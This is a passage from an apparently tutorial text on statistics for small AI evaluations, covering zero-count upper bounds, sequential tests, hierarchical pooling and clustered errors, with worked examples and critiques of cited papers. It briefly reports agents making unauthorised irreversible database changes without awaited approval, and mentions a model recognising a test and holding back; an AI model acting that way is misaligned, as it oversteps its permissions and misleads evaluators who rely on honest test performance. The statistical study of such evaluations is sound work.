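This defence is good for rates in the middle of the range but weaker near zero. Team A's Beta interval starts at 0.2% because it leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the distribution. If the true rate were 0.1%, no result of ten attempts would produce an interval that contained it. Only one in 500 evenly drawn rates would be below 0.2%, so this failure barely affects the average over all of them. After a zero count, it's better to leave out the top 5% and nothing at the bottom, which gives Team A an interval from 0 to 23.8%.

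### How much the prior matters at zero

With the flat prior, Team A's posterior mean is 1/12, or 8.3%. The other common default is Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). Its advantage is that it gives the same conclusions whether the analyst works with probabilities or odds. It adds half a success and half a failure to the data, so the posterior mean is 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The posterior's 95th percentile falls from 23.8% to 17.1%. For Team C, both priors give a mean of exactly 50%.

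Analysts call both priors "noninformative", along with others that put still more weight near 0 and 1. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that priors of this family can push the 95% bound after ten failures arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that an analysis with such a prior cannot count as objective when there are no successes. They also object that every symmetric prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event.

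The prior's influence fades predictably as results accumulate. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict an AI system's success rate on a new benchmark from at most 31 results. The parameters of their Beta prior add up to 2, so after n results the prior mean has a weight of 2/(n + 2) in the estimate. Moving that mean from 10% to 90% shifts the estimate by 13 percentage points after ten results and by less than 5 after 31.

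On 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, prior means across that whole range gave almost equally accurate predictions after 31 results. Giving the prior the weight of 32 results made the predictions clearly worse. A prior mean fitted to millions of public results did no better on average than starting at 50%. These results support using weak priors for ordinary benchmarks, where an error of a few points is tolerable, but for a dangerous capability, the choice between 4.5% and 8.3% could decide whether a model passes.

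### Ruling out a rate

Team A may want to report that the model cannot do the task. Ten failures can't show that the rate is zero, but they do count against high rates. At rate p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 25.9% for ten attempts. (The Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 30.8% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

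The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this "rule of three" in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of an operation with no complications, but only if there were more than 30 patients. With ten attempts, the rule gives 30% instead of the exact 25.9%.

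Two letters about Winkler and colleagues' paper suggested alternatives. In Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 25.6% for Team A. The exact formula printed in his letter has 0.95 where it should have 0.05. Eddings would report every rate whose likelihood is at least some fraction, such as 1/8 or 1/32, of the highest likelihood. For ten failures, those ranges extend from 0 to 19% and 29%, and a fraction of 1/20 gives the exact 95% bound. The method needs no prior, but the reader has to choose a fraction.

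Solving the formula for the number of attempts shows how many a claim requires. Ruling out a rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 attempts without a success, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% while 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, repeatedly gave AI agents tasks in a simulated company database and counted unauthorised, irreversible changes. One task required the agent to stop and wait for approval, and the most capable model tested went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, one run would look safe 84% of the time, and ten runs would all look safe 18% of the time. In the pilot data, across 13 combinations of model and task that had caused damage at least once, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. That average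 is probably too low, because combinations that rarely cause damage were the most likely to show none and be excluded.

A related mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence of no difference. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a success rate of 10%, which produces them 35% of the time, but they are no reason to believe that the rate is low. For studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. It also recommends enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

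Even a tight bound applies only to the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers found its best performance. Better tools or further training may let the model succeed at tasks it used to fail. If Team A made 299 attempts with poor instructions and all failed, it could say that the success rate with those instructions was probably below 1%, but not that a skilled user's rate would be that low.

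### Using an upper bound in a decision

Winkler and colleagues object instead that people use the rule of three's upper bound as if it were an estimate. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a standard X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. But if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data barely distinguish the two agents.

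Their own solution is a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and which gives a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these judgements. After the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%, both below the old agent's known risk.

That is a large change from such weak data. It happens because this Beta distribution puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, a much stronger opinion than the two stated judgements. A doctor asked about it directly might not agree. Winkler and colleagues are right that people should think about their priors, but after a zero count the answer can depend on a part of the prior that nobody thought about. Winkler's reply to the letters asks analysts to show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors, which would expose the problem.

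They give a stronger example of a misleading bound. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the test never gave false positives, she would certainly have it. Using the rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate, the probability that she had it was only about 2%. Using the researchers' own estimate of that rate, one in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The supposedly cautious bound therefore made the disorder seem less likely. For a single event like this, the right false-positive rate to use is the posterior mean.

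Bounds also become too pessimistic when they are combined, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an attack needs two independent steps, and a team has seen 29 attempts at each, all failures. Multiplying the two 95% bounds gives just under 1% for the success rate of the whole attack. With flat priors, the probability that the true rate is higher than that is less than 1%, rather than 5%, so a 95% bound on the whole attack would be lower.

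### How far a clean record should move an opinion

An upper bound shows which rates a clean record rules out, but not how much the record should change someone's beliefs about the remaining rates. Kaur (2026) uses likelihood ratios to measure that change in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which concerns attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Her *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result could change the odds between a higher and a lower harm rate, given a limit on the number of attempts. With a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling on evidence for the lower rate is the factor given by a completely clean record, because no other result supports that rate as strongly.

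Her main example compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, since safety reports often claim to have halved a risk. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. If none produces harm, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally probable would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. The same result rules out rates above 0.57% by the exact formula. So the test is quite good at excluding a rate of 1%, but almost useless for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%.

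The number of clean prompts needed to change the odds by a given factor is inversely proportional to the rate. To halve the odds that the higher of two rates is the true one, a tester needs 138 clean prompts when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 1,386 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, even halving the odds is impossible once the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than this, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

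She would set the required factor by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are even, the clean record must reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for the 1% comparison and 92,097 when the higher rate is 0.01%.

The ratio of 0.77 depends on the choice of 0.05% as the comparison rate. If the comparison is instead with a model that never causes harm, the same clean record gives a ratio of 0.59. The ceiling therefore depends on which two rates are compared as well as on the test, and a laboratory could make its benchmark look stronger or weaker by choosing a different pair.

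Kaur reports that with 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results are evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, as she acknowledges later in the paper. The expected number of harmful outputs is 5.2 at 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. The comparison is easy to misread as meaning that a clean record can outweigh a discovered failure.

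The most useful part of her argument extends the calculation to skilled testers who adapt their methods. Suppose their campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds of danger by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. The success rate that red-teamers usually report is not enough to distinguish these cases.

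Kaur suggests measuring the first figure on a model known to have the capability. The second is harder to obtain, and the first will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and holds back. She also warns against counting each prompt in an adaptive campaign as a separate attempt, because each depends on the last. A campaign of a hundred prompts is one attempt. (Similar prompts in a fixed benchmark are not fully independent either, so 520 of them are worth fewer than 520.)

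### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Confidence intervals and the exact upper bound assume that the team fixed the number of attempts in advance, whereas posteriors and likelihood ratios depend only on the results. Suppose a team plans 29 attempts, which would rule out a rate of 10% if none succeeded, but sees one success and decides to continue. One success in 46 attempts would also rule out 10% if the team had planned 46 from the start. But a team that accepts either result has a 7% chance of ruling out 10% when the true rate is 10%, instead of 5%.

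Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats absence as a claim that the rate is below a chosen safety threshold. The team must assume the rate is at or above the threshold until the results would be too improbable for a rate at the threshold. The paper offers an exact test for a fixed number of attempts and a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data and needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

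The sequential version builds on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. Suppose the team compares the threshold rate of 10% with a rate of 1% and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. Every failure multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and every success multiplies it by 0.1. The team declares the rate low if the ratio reaches 19 and high if it falls to 1/19.

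After 31 failures in a row, the team can stop and declare the rate low. If there is one success, the team needs 57 attempts in total to reach that conclusion. Two successes in the first 19 attempts end the test with the opposite conclusion. If the rate really is 1%, the test takes about 40 attempts on average, about 35% fewer than the 61 needed by a plan with a fixed number of attempts and the same error limits. The fixed plan allows up to two successes.

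A team that sees no successes saves no attempts compared with the simple rule, which requires 29 failures in a row. No valid test could stop sooner, because 28 failures in a row have a 5.2% probability at a rate of 10%, which is still above 5%. The saving comes from not having to plan for a few successes that usually don't happen.

The sequential test also needs a second rate, here 1%. If the team compared 10% with 5% instead, it would need 55 failures in a row rather than 31. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which examines the same test for automated driving, calls the usual way of choosing the second rate arbitrary and notes that the choice greatly affects the amount of testing.

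Testing many capabilities makes it more likely that at least one will be wrongly ruled out, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate among the tests. With ten capabilities, a team would need 51 attempts without a success for each one, instead of 29, to rule out a rate of 10%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises against strict corrections of this kind because they can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because a stricter test makes harm harder to report in a study that looks for signs of harm, but makes safety harder to claim in a test for absence.

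"Absent" in this framework means only that the rate is below the threshold, and statistics cannot determine where the threshold should be. A model with a rate of 1% would usually pass the test above, but someone who made a thousand attempts would expect about ten successes.

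## Combining several trials that may differ

Each of the three teams made only ten attempts, so their intervals are wide and a reader will want to combine their results. *Complete pooling* treats all the attempts as if one team had made them. *No pooling* estimates each team's rate from its own results alone. *Partial pooling* estimates each team's rate mostly from its own results but partly from the others'. With counts of 0, 1 and 5, the choice of method changes both the estimates and how certain they look.

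### Complete pooling and its assumption

Complete pooling gives 6 successes in 30 attempts, or 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9.5% to 37.3%. This interval is about half as wide as Team C's.

The calculation assumes that all thirty attempts share one rate. If they do, the six successes are equally likely to fall on any six attempts. Of the 593,775 ways to choose six attempts from thirty, only 15,750 divide the successes at least as unevenly as 5, 1 and 0, so a split at least this uneven would happen about 2.7% of the time. This is a better check than the earlier 10% figure, which ignored the low results of the other two teams. It makes a common rate doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

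Complete pooling also gives the most weight to the team that made the most attempts. If Team C had made 100 attempts with 50 successes, the pooled rate would be 51 of 120, or 42.5%, even though no team's own success rate would have changed.

No pooling avoids the assumption, but it treats each team's results as irrelevant to the others. A reader who knows that Team C saw five successes would probably not take Team A's zero at face value. Three separate estimates also don't provide a prediction for a fourth team.

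### The variance of an average of rates

Averaging the three teams' success shares also gives 20%, but the standard error of that average should reflect the differences between teams. Write pᵢ for team i's true rate and p̂ᵢ for the share of its N attempts that succeed. Suppose the teams are a random sample from all the teams that might have done the testing, and that the rates of all those teams have mean μ and variance τ². Team i's result can then miss μ for two reasons:

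p̂ᵢ − μ = (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − μ).

The first bracket is luck in the team's attempts, and the second is the difference between this team and the average team. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. The product averages zero, because luck averages zero whatever the team's rate is. The first square averages w/N, where w is again the mean of p(1 − p), here over all teams, and the second averages τ². The variance of one team's result is therefore τ² + w/N. This is the *law of total variance*: the total is the variance between trials plus the mean variance within them. Averaging M independent teams divides it by M, which gives the formula used earlier to compare adding teams with adding attempts:

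(τ² + w/N)/M.

For the three teams, the squared distances of 0, 10% and 50% from their mean add up to 0.14. Dividing by 2 gives a sample variance of 0.07, which estimates τ² + w/N. The chance variation within each team, estimated by p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1), is 0, 0.010 and 0.028, with a mean of about 0.013. Subtracting this mean from 0.07 leaves 0.057 as the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

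The standard error of the average is √(0.07/3), or 0.153. Under complete pooling it would be √(0.2 × 0.8/30), or 0.073, less than half as large.

An *effective sample size* expresses the loss as a number of attempts. If every attempt came from a different, randomly chosen team, the attempts would be independent, and about seven would give a standard error of 0.153 (0.16/0.153² ≈ 7). The thirty attempts therefore carry about as much information about teams in general as seven independent ones. If τ really is 24 points, even an unlimited number of attempts by three teams would carry only about as much information as eight independent attempts.

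The larger standard error applies to the average over all possible teams. The average of these three teams' rates alone doesn't need τ², since no other teams are involved, so its standard error is √(w/(MN)), about 6.5 points. Complete pooling gives 7.3 points, which is slightly too large for the average of these three teams and much too small for the average over all possible teams.

### The beta-binomial hierarchical model

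Partial pooling needs a model of how the teams' rates are distributed. The *beta-binomial* model has three levels:

1. A Beta distribution with unknown parameters α and β describes the rates of all possible teams.
2. Each team's rate pᵢ is an independent draw from that distribution.
3. Given its rate, team i's number of successes sᵢ in nᵢ attempts is a binomial count.

Averaging the binomial probability over the possible rates gives the probability of s successes in n attempts by a randomly chosen team. It is

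C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s)/B(α, β),

where C(n, s) is the number of possible orders and B is the function that makes the area under a Beta curve equal to one.

A simple way to fit the model is to match its mean and variance to the estimates above. A Beta distribution with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). A mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.057 give α = 0.36 and β = 1.43. This distribution is highest at zero, with a long tail towards high rates. Under it, 44% of teams would see no successes in ten attempts, compared with 11% if every team had a rate of 20%. The three observed counts are jointly about four times as probable under the fitted model as under a common rate of 20%. This is only modest evidence that the rates differ, especially since the model was fitted to the same counts.

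The fitted distribution then acts as the prior for each team, whose posterior mean is (α + sᵢ)/(α + β + nᵢ).

| Method | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling (τ = 0) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Partial pooling, τ = 10 points | 12% | 16% | 32% |
| Partial pooling, τ = 24 points | 3.0% | 11.5% | 45.5% |
| No pooling | 0% | 10% | 50% |

With τ at 24 points, each estimate moves 15% of the way from the team's own share towards 20%, which is called *shrinkage*. A team that sees five successes in ten might have a rate of 40% and good luck, or a rate of 60% and bad luck. Good luck is the likelier explanation because a rate of 40% is more common than 60% in the fitted distribution. The more attempts a team makes, the less its estimate moves. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, Team C's estimate would be 49.5%.

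The table also shows how strongly the answer depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from three trials. The calculation treats α and β as known, so it understates the uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on α and β, and with so few trials that prior can strongly affect the result.

Shrinkage also treats the teams as exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one team's rate to be higher than another's. If Team C allowed an hour per attempt and the others ten minutes, there is little reason to pull its estimate towards theirs. A better model would include the time limit as a possible cause of the difference. A safety assessment of dangerous capabilities may be most concerned with what the best testers can get a model to do, and pulling their result towards those of weaker testers could hide the most relevant evidence.

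A strong prior can also produce a conclusion by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) recommends the hierarchical beta-binomial model for averaging a system's accuracy over several tasks. In its simulated example, model B is truly better than model A on one of three tasks, where B answers 115 of 200 questions correctly and A answers 100. The models are equally good on the other two tasks, which are much larger, and their scores there are identical. A 95% interval from resampling the data includes zero difference, but the hierarchical model's interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favor.

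Longjohn and colleagues present this as a case where the hierarchical model gave the right result and resampling did not, but the result came mostly from their prior. The prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers for each model, and it set A's accuracy at 50% and B's at 52.5%. If both models had answered 100 of the 200 questions correctly, the same prior would still have put B ahead by about 1.2 points, instead of 1.3. The example is therefore very little evidence on whether partial pooling is better than resampling.

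### Clustered standard errors

In most AI benchmarks, the question or task takes the place of the team. The same formulas apply, but there are usually hundreds of questions instead of three teams.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes an approach that doesn't assume a distribution for the rates. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If they come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, he recommends a *clustered standard error*. For every pair of questions in a group, this method multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the ordinary variance calculation. If answers in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

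Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM poses the same math problems in several languages. The effective number of questions is the actual number divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective questions |
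|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Although DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, its effective number of questions is only about a third as large.

The formula gives too small a standard error when there are very few groups. For the three teams, it gives 12.5 points instead of 15.3, because it doesn't correct for estimating the average from only three groups. With 588 groups, the correction would make no visible difference.

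Miller also uses the law of total variance to decide how often to repeat each question. If question difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

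He warns against lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove the variation within questions. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. In his example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions no longer reduces any of the variance.

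### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) call error bars like Miller's a good start but object that they rely on large samples. Their framework, *HiBayES*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical Bayesian models instead. The institute's announcement of *HiBayES* gives cost as a reason for working with small samples, since the computation for one difficult task can cost hundreds of dollars.

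HiBayES usually models the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate p. Each group has its own value, drawn from a normal distribution around a common mean. This makes it easy to nest groups within larger groups, or to include factors such as how much reasoning a model does before answering.

The first application tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates a success rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Complete pooling would give about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. This is the same problem as Team C making 100 attempts. HiBayES puts the overall rate midway between the two subjects, with an interval wide enough to span both. The hierarchical estimate seems better if the two subjects are equally important.

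Luettgau and colleagues also say that the ordinary standard errors for the two subjects are too small, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which should be about twice as wide on each side. The ordinary 95% intervals are 47% ± 2.8 points for coding and 84% ± 0.9 points for reasoning, almost the same as the hierarchical model's. With thousands of answers, partial pooling hardly changes the estimate for either subject.

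The third application is closer to the three-team problem. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Each model attempted most tasks ten times in each setting, and for most tasks it succeeded either every time or never. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern poorly because it predicts many more results in between. A beta-binomial model, which allows each task its own success probability, did better on a measure of expected accuracy on new data. More reasoning helped the model o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but clearly helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

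Repeated attempts at a task add little when their results vary little. If every task had a rate of exactly 0 or 1, the variance within tasks would be zero, and nine more attempts at each task would not improve the estimate of average performance.

Luettgau and colleagues claim that their framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Each small group in the GAIA data has only ten attempts, but the full dataset has 11,650 attempts and 165 tasks from which to estimate how much rates vary. This is good evidence for partial pooling with many small trials, but it does not show that the method works for three teams. Some of the published models also use a prior under which groups with rates near 20% typically differ by only a percentage point or two.

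By contrast, the package evalstats, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 data points, so it would report none for any of the three teams' results taken separately.

HiBayES also treats two models as equivalent in performance if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, a rule that is unsafe in small trials. Suppose one model succeeds in one of two attempts and another in 80 of 100. With flat priors, their intervals run from about 9% to 91% and from 71% to 87%, so the rule would count them as equivalent. The first interval is wide only because two attempts give almost no information about the model's success rate. An equivalence test on the difference between the two rates would avoid this mistake.

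Longjohn and colleagues point out that two models' 95% intervals may overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant, so they also calculate intervals for the differences.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the same problem in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The paper distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been included.

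Benchmark accuracy corresponds here to the average rate of teams A, B and C, which has a standard error of 6.5 points. Generalized accuracy corresponds to the average rate over all possible teams, which has a standard error of 15.3 points. Neither is more correct in general. A company choosing among these three teams' setups might want the first, while a regulator asking what an unknown user could achieve needs at least the second.

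Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and compared several ways to calculate the uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model can clearly beat another on a fixed test without good evidence that it would do better on a new test of the same kind.

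Generalized linear mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. In these hierarchical models, the odds of a correct answer depend on the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are drawn from a common distribution. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions, and NIST says it holds when the model is well specified. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

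A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeats of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about reading tables and a set about whether arguments are valid. Despite the similar averages, their results on the table problems varied less between repeats of a question and more between questions. Adding repeats would therefore be relatively more useful for the argument problems, and adding questions for the table problems.

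### Results for repeated attempts

Tironi and colleagues make the beta-binomial model more flexible by allowing it to combine up to four Beta distributions. They tested their method on 104 combinations of AI model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. Using only five attempts per task, they estimated the probability that 60 attempts would all succeed and the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over every k from 1 to 60.

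The simple method treats a task's observed success rate as its true rate, so a task solved five times out of five seems certain to be solved 60 times in a row. The Beta model instead uses the other tasks to estimate how many such perfect records are probably due to luck. On 3,600 science questions, it reduced the average error for the two quantities from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. On two collections of mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 tasks each, it reduced the error from 12.9 to 4.8 points and from 14.8 to 6.6 points.

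One Beta distribution was enough in 95% of the fits. Fitting helped mainly in predicting runs longer than the testers had observed. When there were enough attempts to count runs of the required length directly, a standard unbiased count was more accurate on all three collections.

With five attempts at each of 30 mathematics tasks, the 95% intervals were on average 25 to 30 points wide, depending on the quantity. For one model on the 3,600 science questions, they averaged less than 3 points. The number of attempts per task was the same, so most of the difference must come from the number of tasks. Tironi and colleagues report that on one 30-task benchmark, all 60 intervals contained the value from the full 80 attempts. This test is easier than it sounds because the intervals allow for the uncertainty from sampling only 30 tasks, while the full results came from those same 30 tasks.

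Milletarì and Kundu applied the total-variance formula to an AI agent before and after additional training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The standard errors of the two rates were 3.0 and 3.4 points, so the difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points if the two results were independent. Comparing the two versions task by task reduced it to 1.2 points, because tasks that were hard for one version tended to be hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. If each of the three teams tested an old and a new model in the same way, a lasting difference between the teams would also largely cancel out of the comparison.

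The average combined gains on some tasks with losses on others. After training, the agent did better on 69 of the 104 banking tasks and worse on 28. The trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the difference in the chance of at least one success in five attempts was not statistically significant, and with 20 attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. Someone worried about a user who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds would therefore see little difference between the two versions.

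## How uncertain the variation between trials is when trials are few

The estimate of 24 percentage points for tau is based on only three rates, the teams' 0%, 10% and 50%. More attempts by the same teams would measure each rate more precisely but wouldn't add a fourth. Much of the work on estimating tau from few trials comes from *meta-analysis*, the combining of results from separate studies, because medical reviewers often have only a few trials of a treatment.

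### A spread measured from three rates

If each team made a million attempts and the shares stayed at 0%, 10% and 50%, the teams would know their own rates almost exactly, and the standard deviation of those three rates would be 26 percentage points. But tau is the standard deviation across all the teams that might have done the testing, and three teams can easily be more or less alike than teams in general. If the rates of all possible teams follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for tau runs from 14 to 166 points. The standard deviation of rates cannot exceed 50 points, so the interval gives no useful upper limit on tau.

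With few trials, the standard error of the average is also a poor estimate, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval too narrow. Student's t distribution gives a larger multiplier.

| Trials | 95% interval for tau, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation | t multiplier | How often an interval using 1.96 contains the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 12.7 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 | 81% |
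| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 | 92% |

The three teams' average is 20%, with a standard error of 15.3 points. Using a multiplier of 4.30 on the standard error gives a 95% interval from −46% to 86%. Since a rate can't be negative, the interval excludes only averages above 86%. A multiplier of 1.96 would give −10% to 50%, which looks more informative but is too narrow to be a 95% interval.

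Bowyer and colleagues dismiss t-intervals for the difference between two models because the intervals can be more than 100 points wide when there are few attempts. The difference between two rates can be anywhere from -100 to +100 points, so an interval that wide gives very little information.

### Estimates of zero and the Hartung-Knapp correction

A common way to estimate tau, named after DerSimonian and Laird, resembles the subtraction used for the three teams. It measures how much the results differ and takes away the difference that chance alone would produce. With vᵢ as the estimated chance variance of trial i's result and wᵢ = 1/vᵢ as its weight, it computes

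Q = Σ wᵢ(p̂ᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the weighted average. If all M trials share one rate, Q averages about M − 1. The estimate of τ² is Q − (M − 1), divided by a constant that depends on the weights, and any negative answer becomes zero.

The formula fails for the three teams because Team A's estimated variance is zero, which makes its weight infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, which amounts to using a weak prior.

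Suppose instead that the counts were 1, 2 and 3. Q is then about 1.4, which is below 2, so the estimate of tau is zero. The standard error of the average is 6.7 points, as if all thirty attempts shared one rate. But a zero estimate is poor evidence for a common rate. If the average rate were 20% and the true tau were 10 points, the simpler unweighted subtraction would still give zero about 42% of the time for three teams with ten attempts each, assuming that the rates follow a Beta distribution.

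Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, advise readers to assume that there is some variation between trials even when the estimate is zero. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a simulation study of these methods, cites earlier work showing that the conventional approach can overstate precision.

Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed a correction that calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the results around their average and uses the t multiplier. A zero estimate of tau therefore no longer makes the interval narrow by itself. When every trial has the same weight, the corrected interval is the t-interval above, which is −46% to 86% for the three teams.

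With two trials, the multiplier of 12.7 makes the correction almost useless. Teams B and C alone would give an average of 30% with an interval from −224% to 284%. The correction can also make the interval too narrow. If two teams both saw two successes in ten, the scatter would be zero and the interval would contain only 20%. Two teams of this size with a common rate of 20% would see equal counts, and so get an interval of zero width, 22% of the time. Mátrai and colleagues note that the corrected standard error is usually larger than the conventional one but occasionally smaller. Some analysts use whichever is larger, which prevents intervals this narrow but doesn't help with the very wide ones.

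### Eight schools cut down to three

A full Bayesian analysis averages over all possible values of tau, weighted by a prior, instead of choosing one estimate. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compares several priors on an example from Donald Rubin. Eight schools each ran an experiment to measure how much coaching raised scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college admissions test scored from 200 to 800. Here tau is the standard deviation of the true coaching effects between schools, and Gelman considers 100 points a realistic upper limit.

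With all eight schools, a uniform prior, which treats every positive value of tau as equally plausible, works well. Most of the posterior lies below 20 points, with a modest tail above. The inverse-gamma prior, a supposedly neutral alternative, does much worse. One version puts most of its probability between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior largely matches it. Another has an even sharper peak near zero and distorts the result further.

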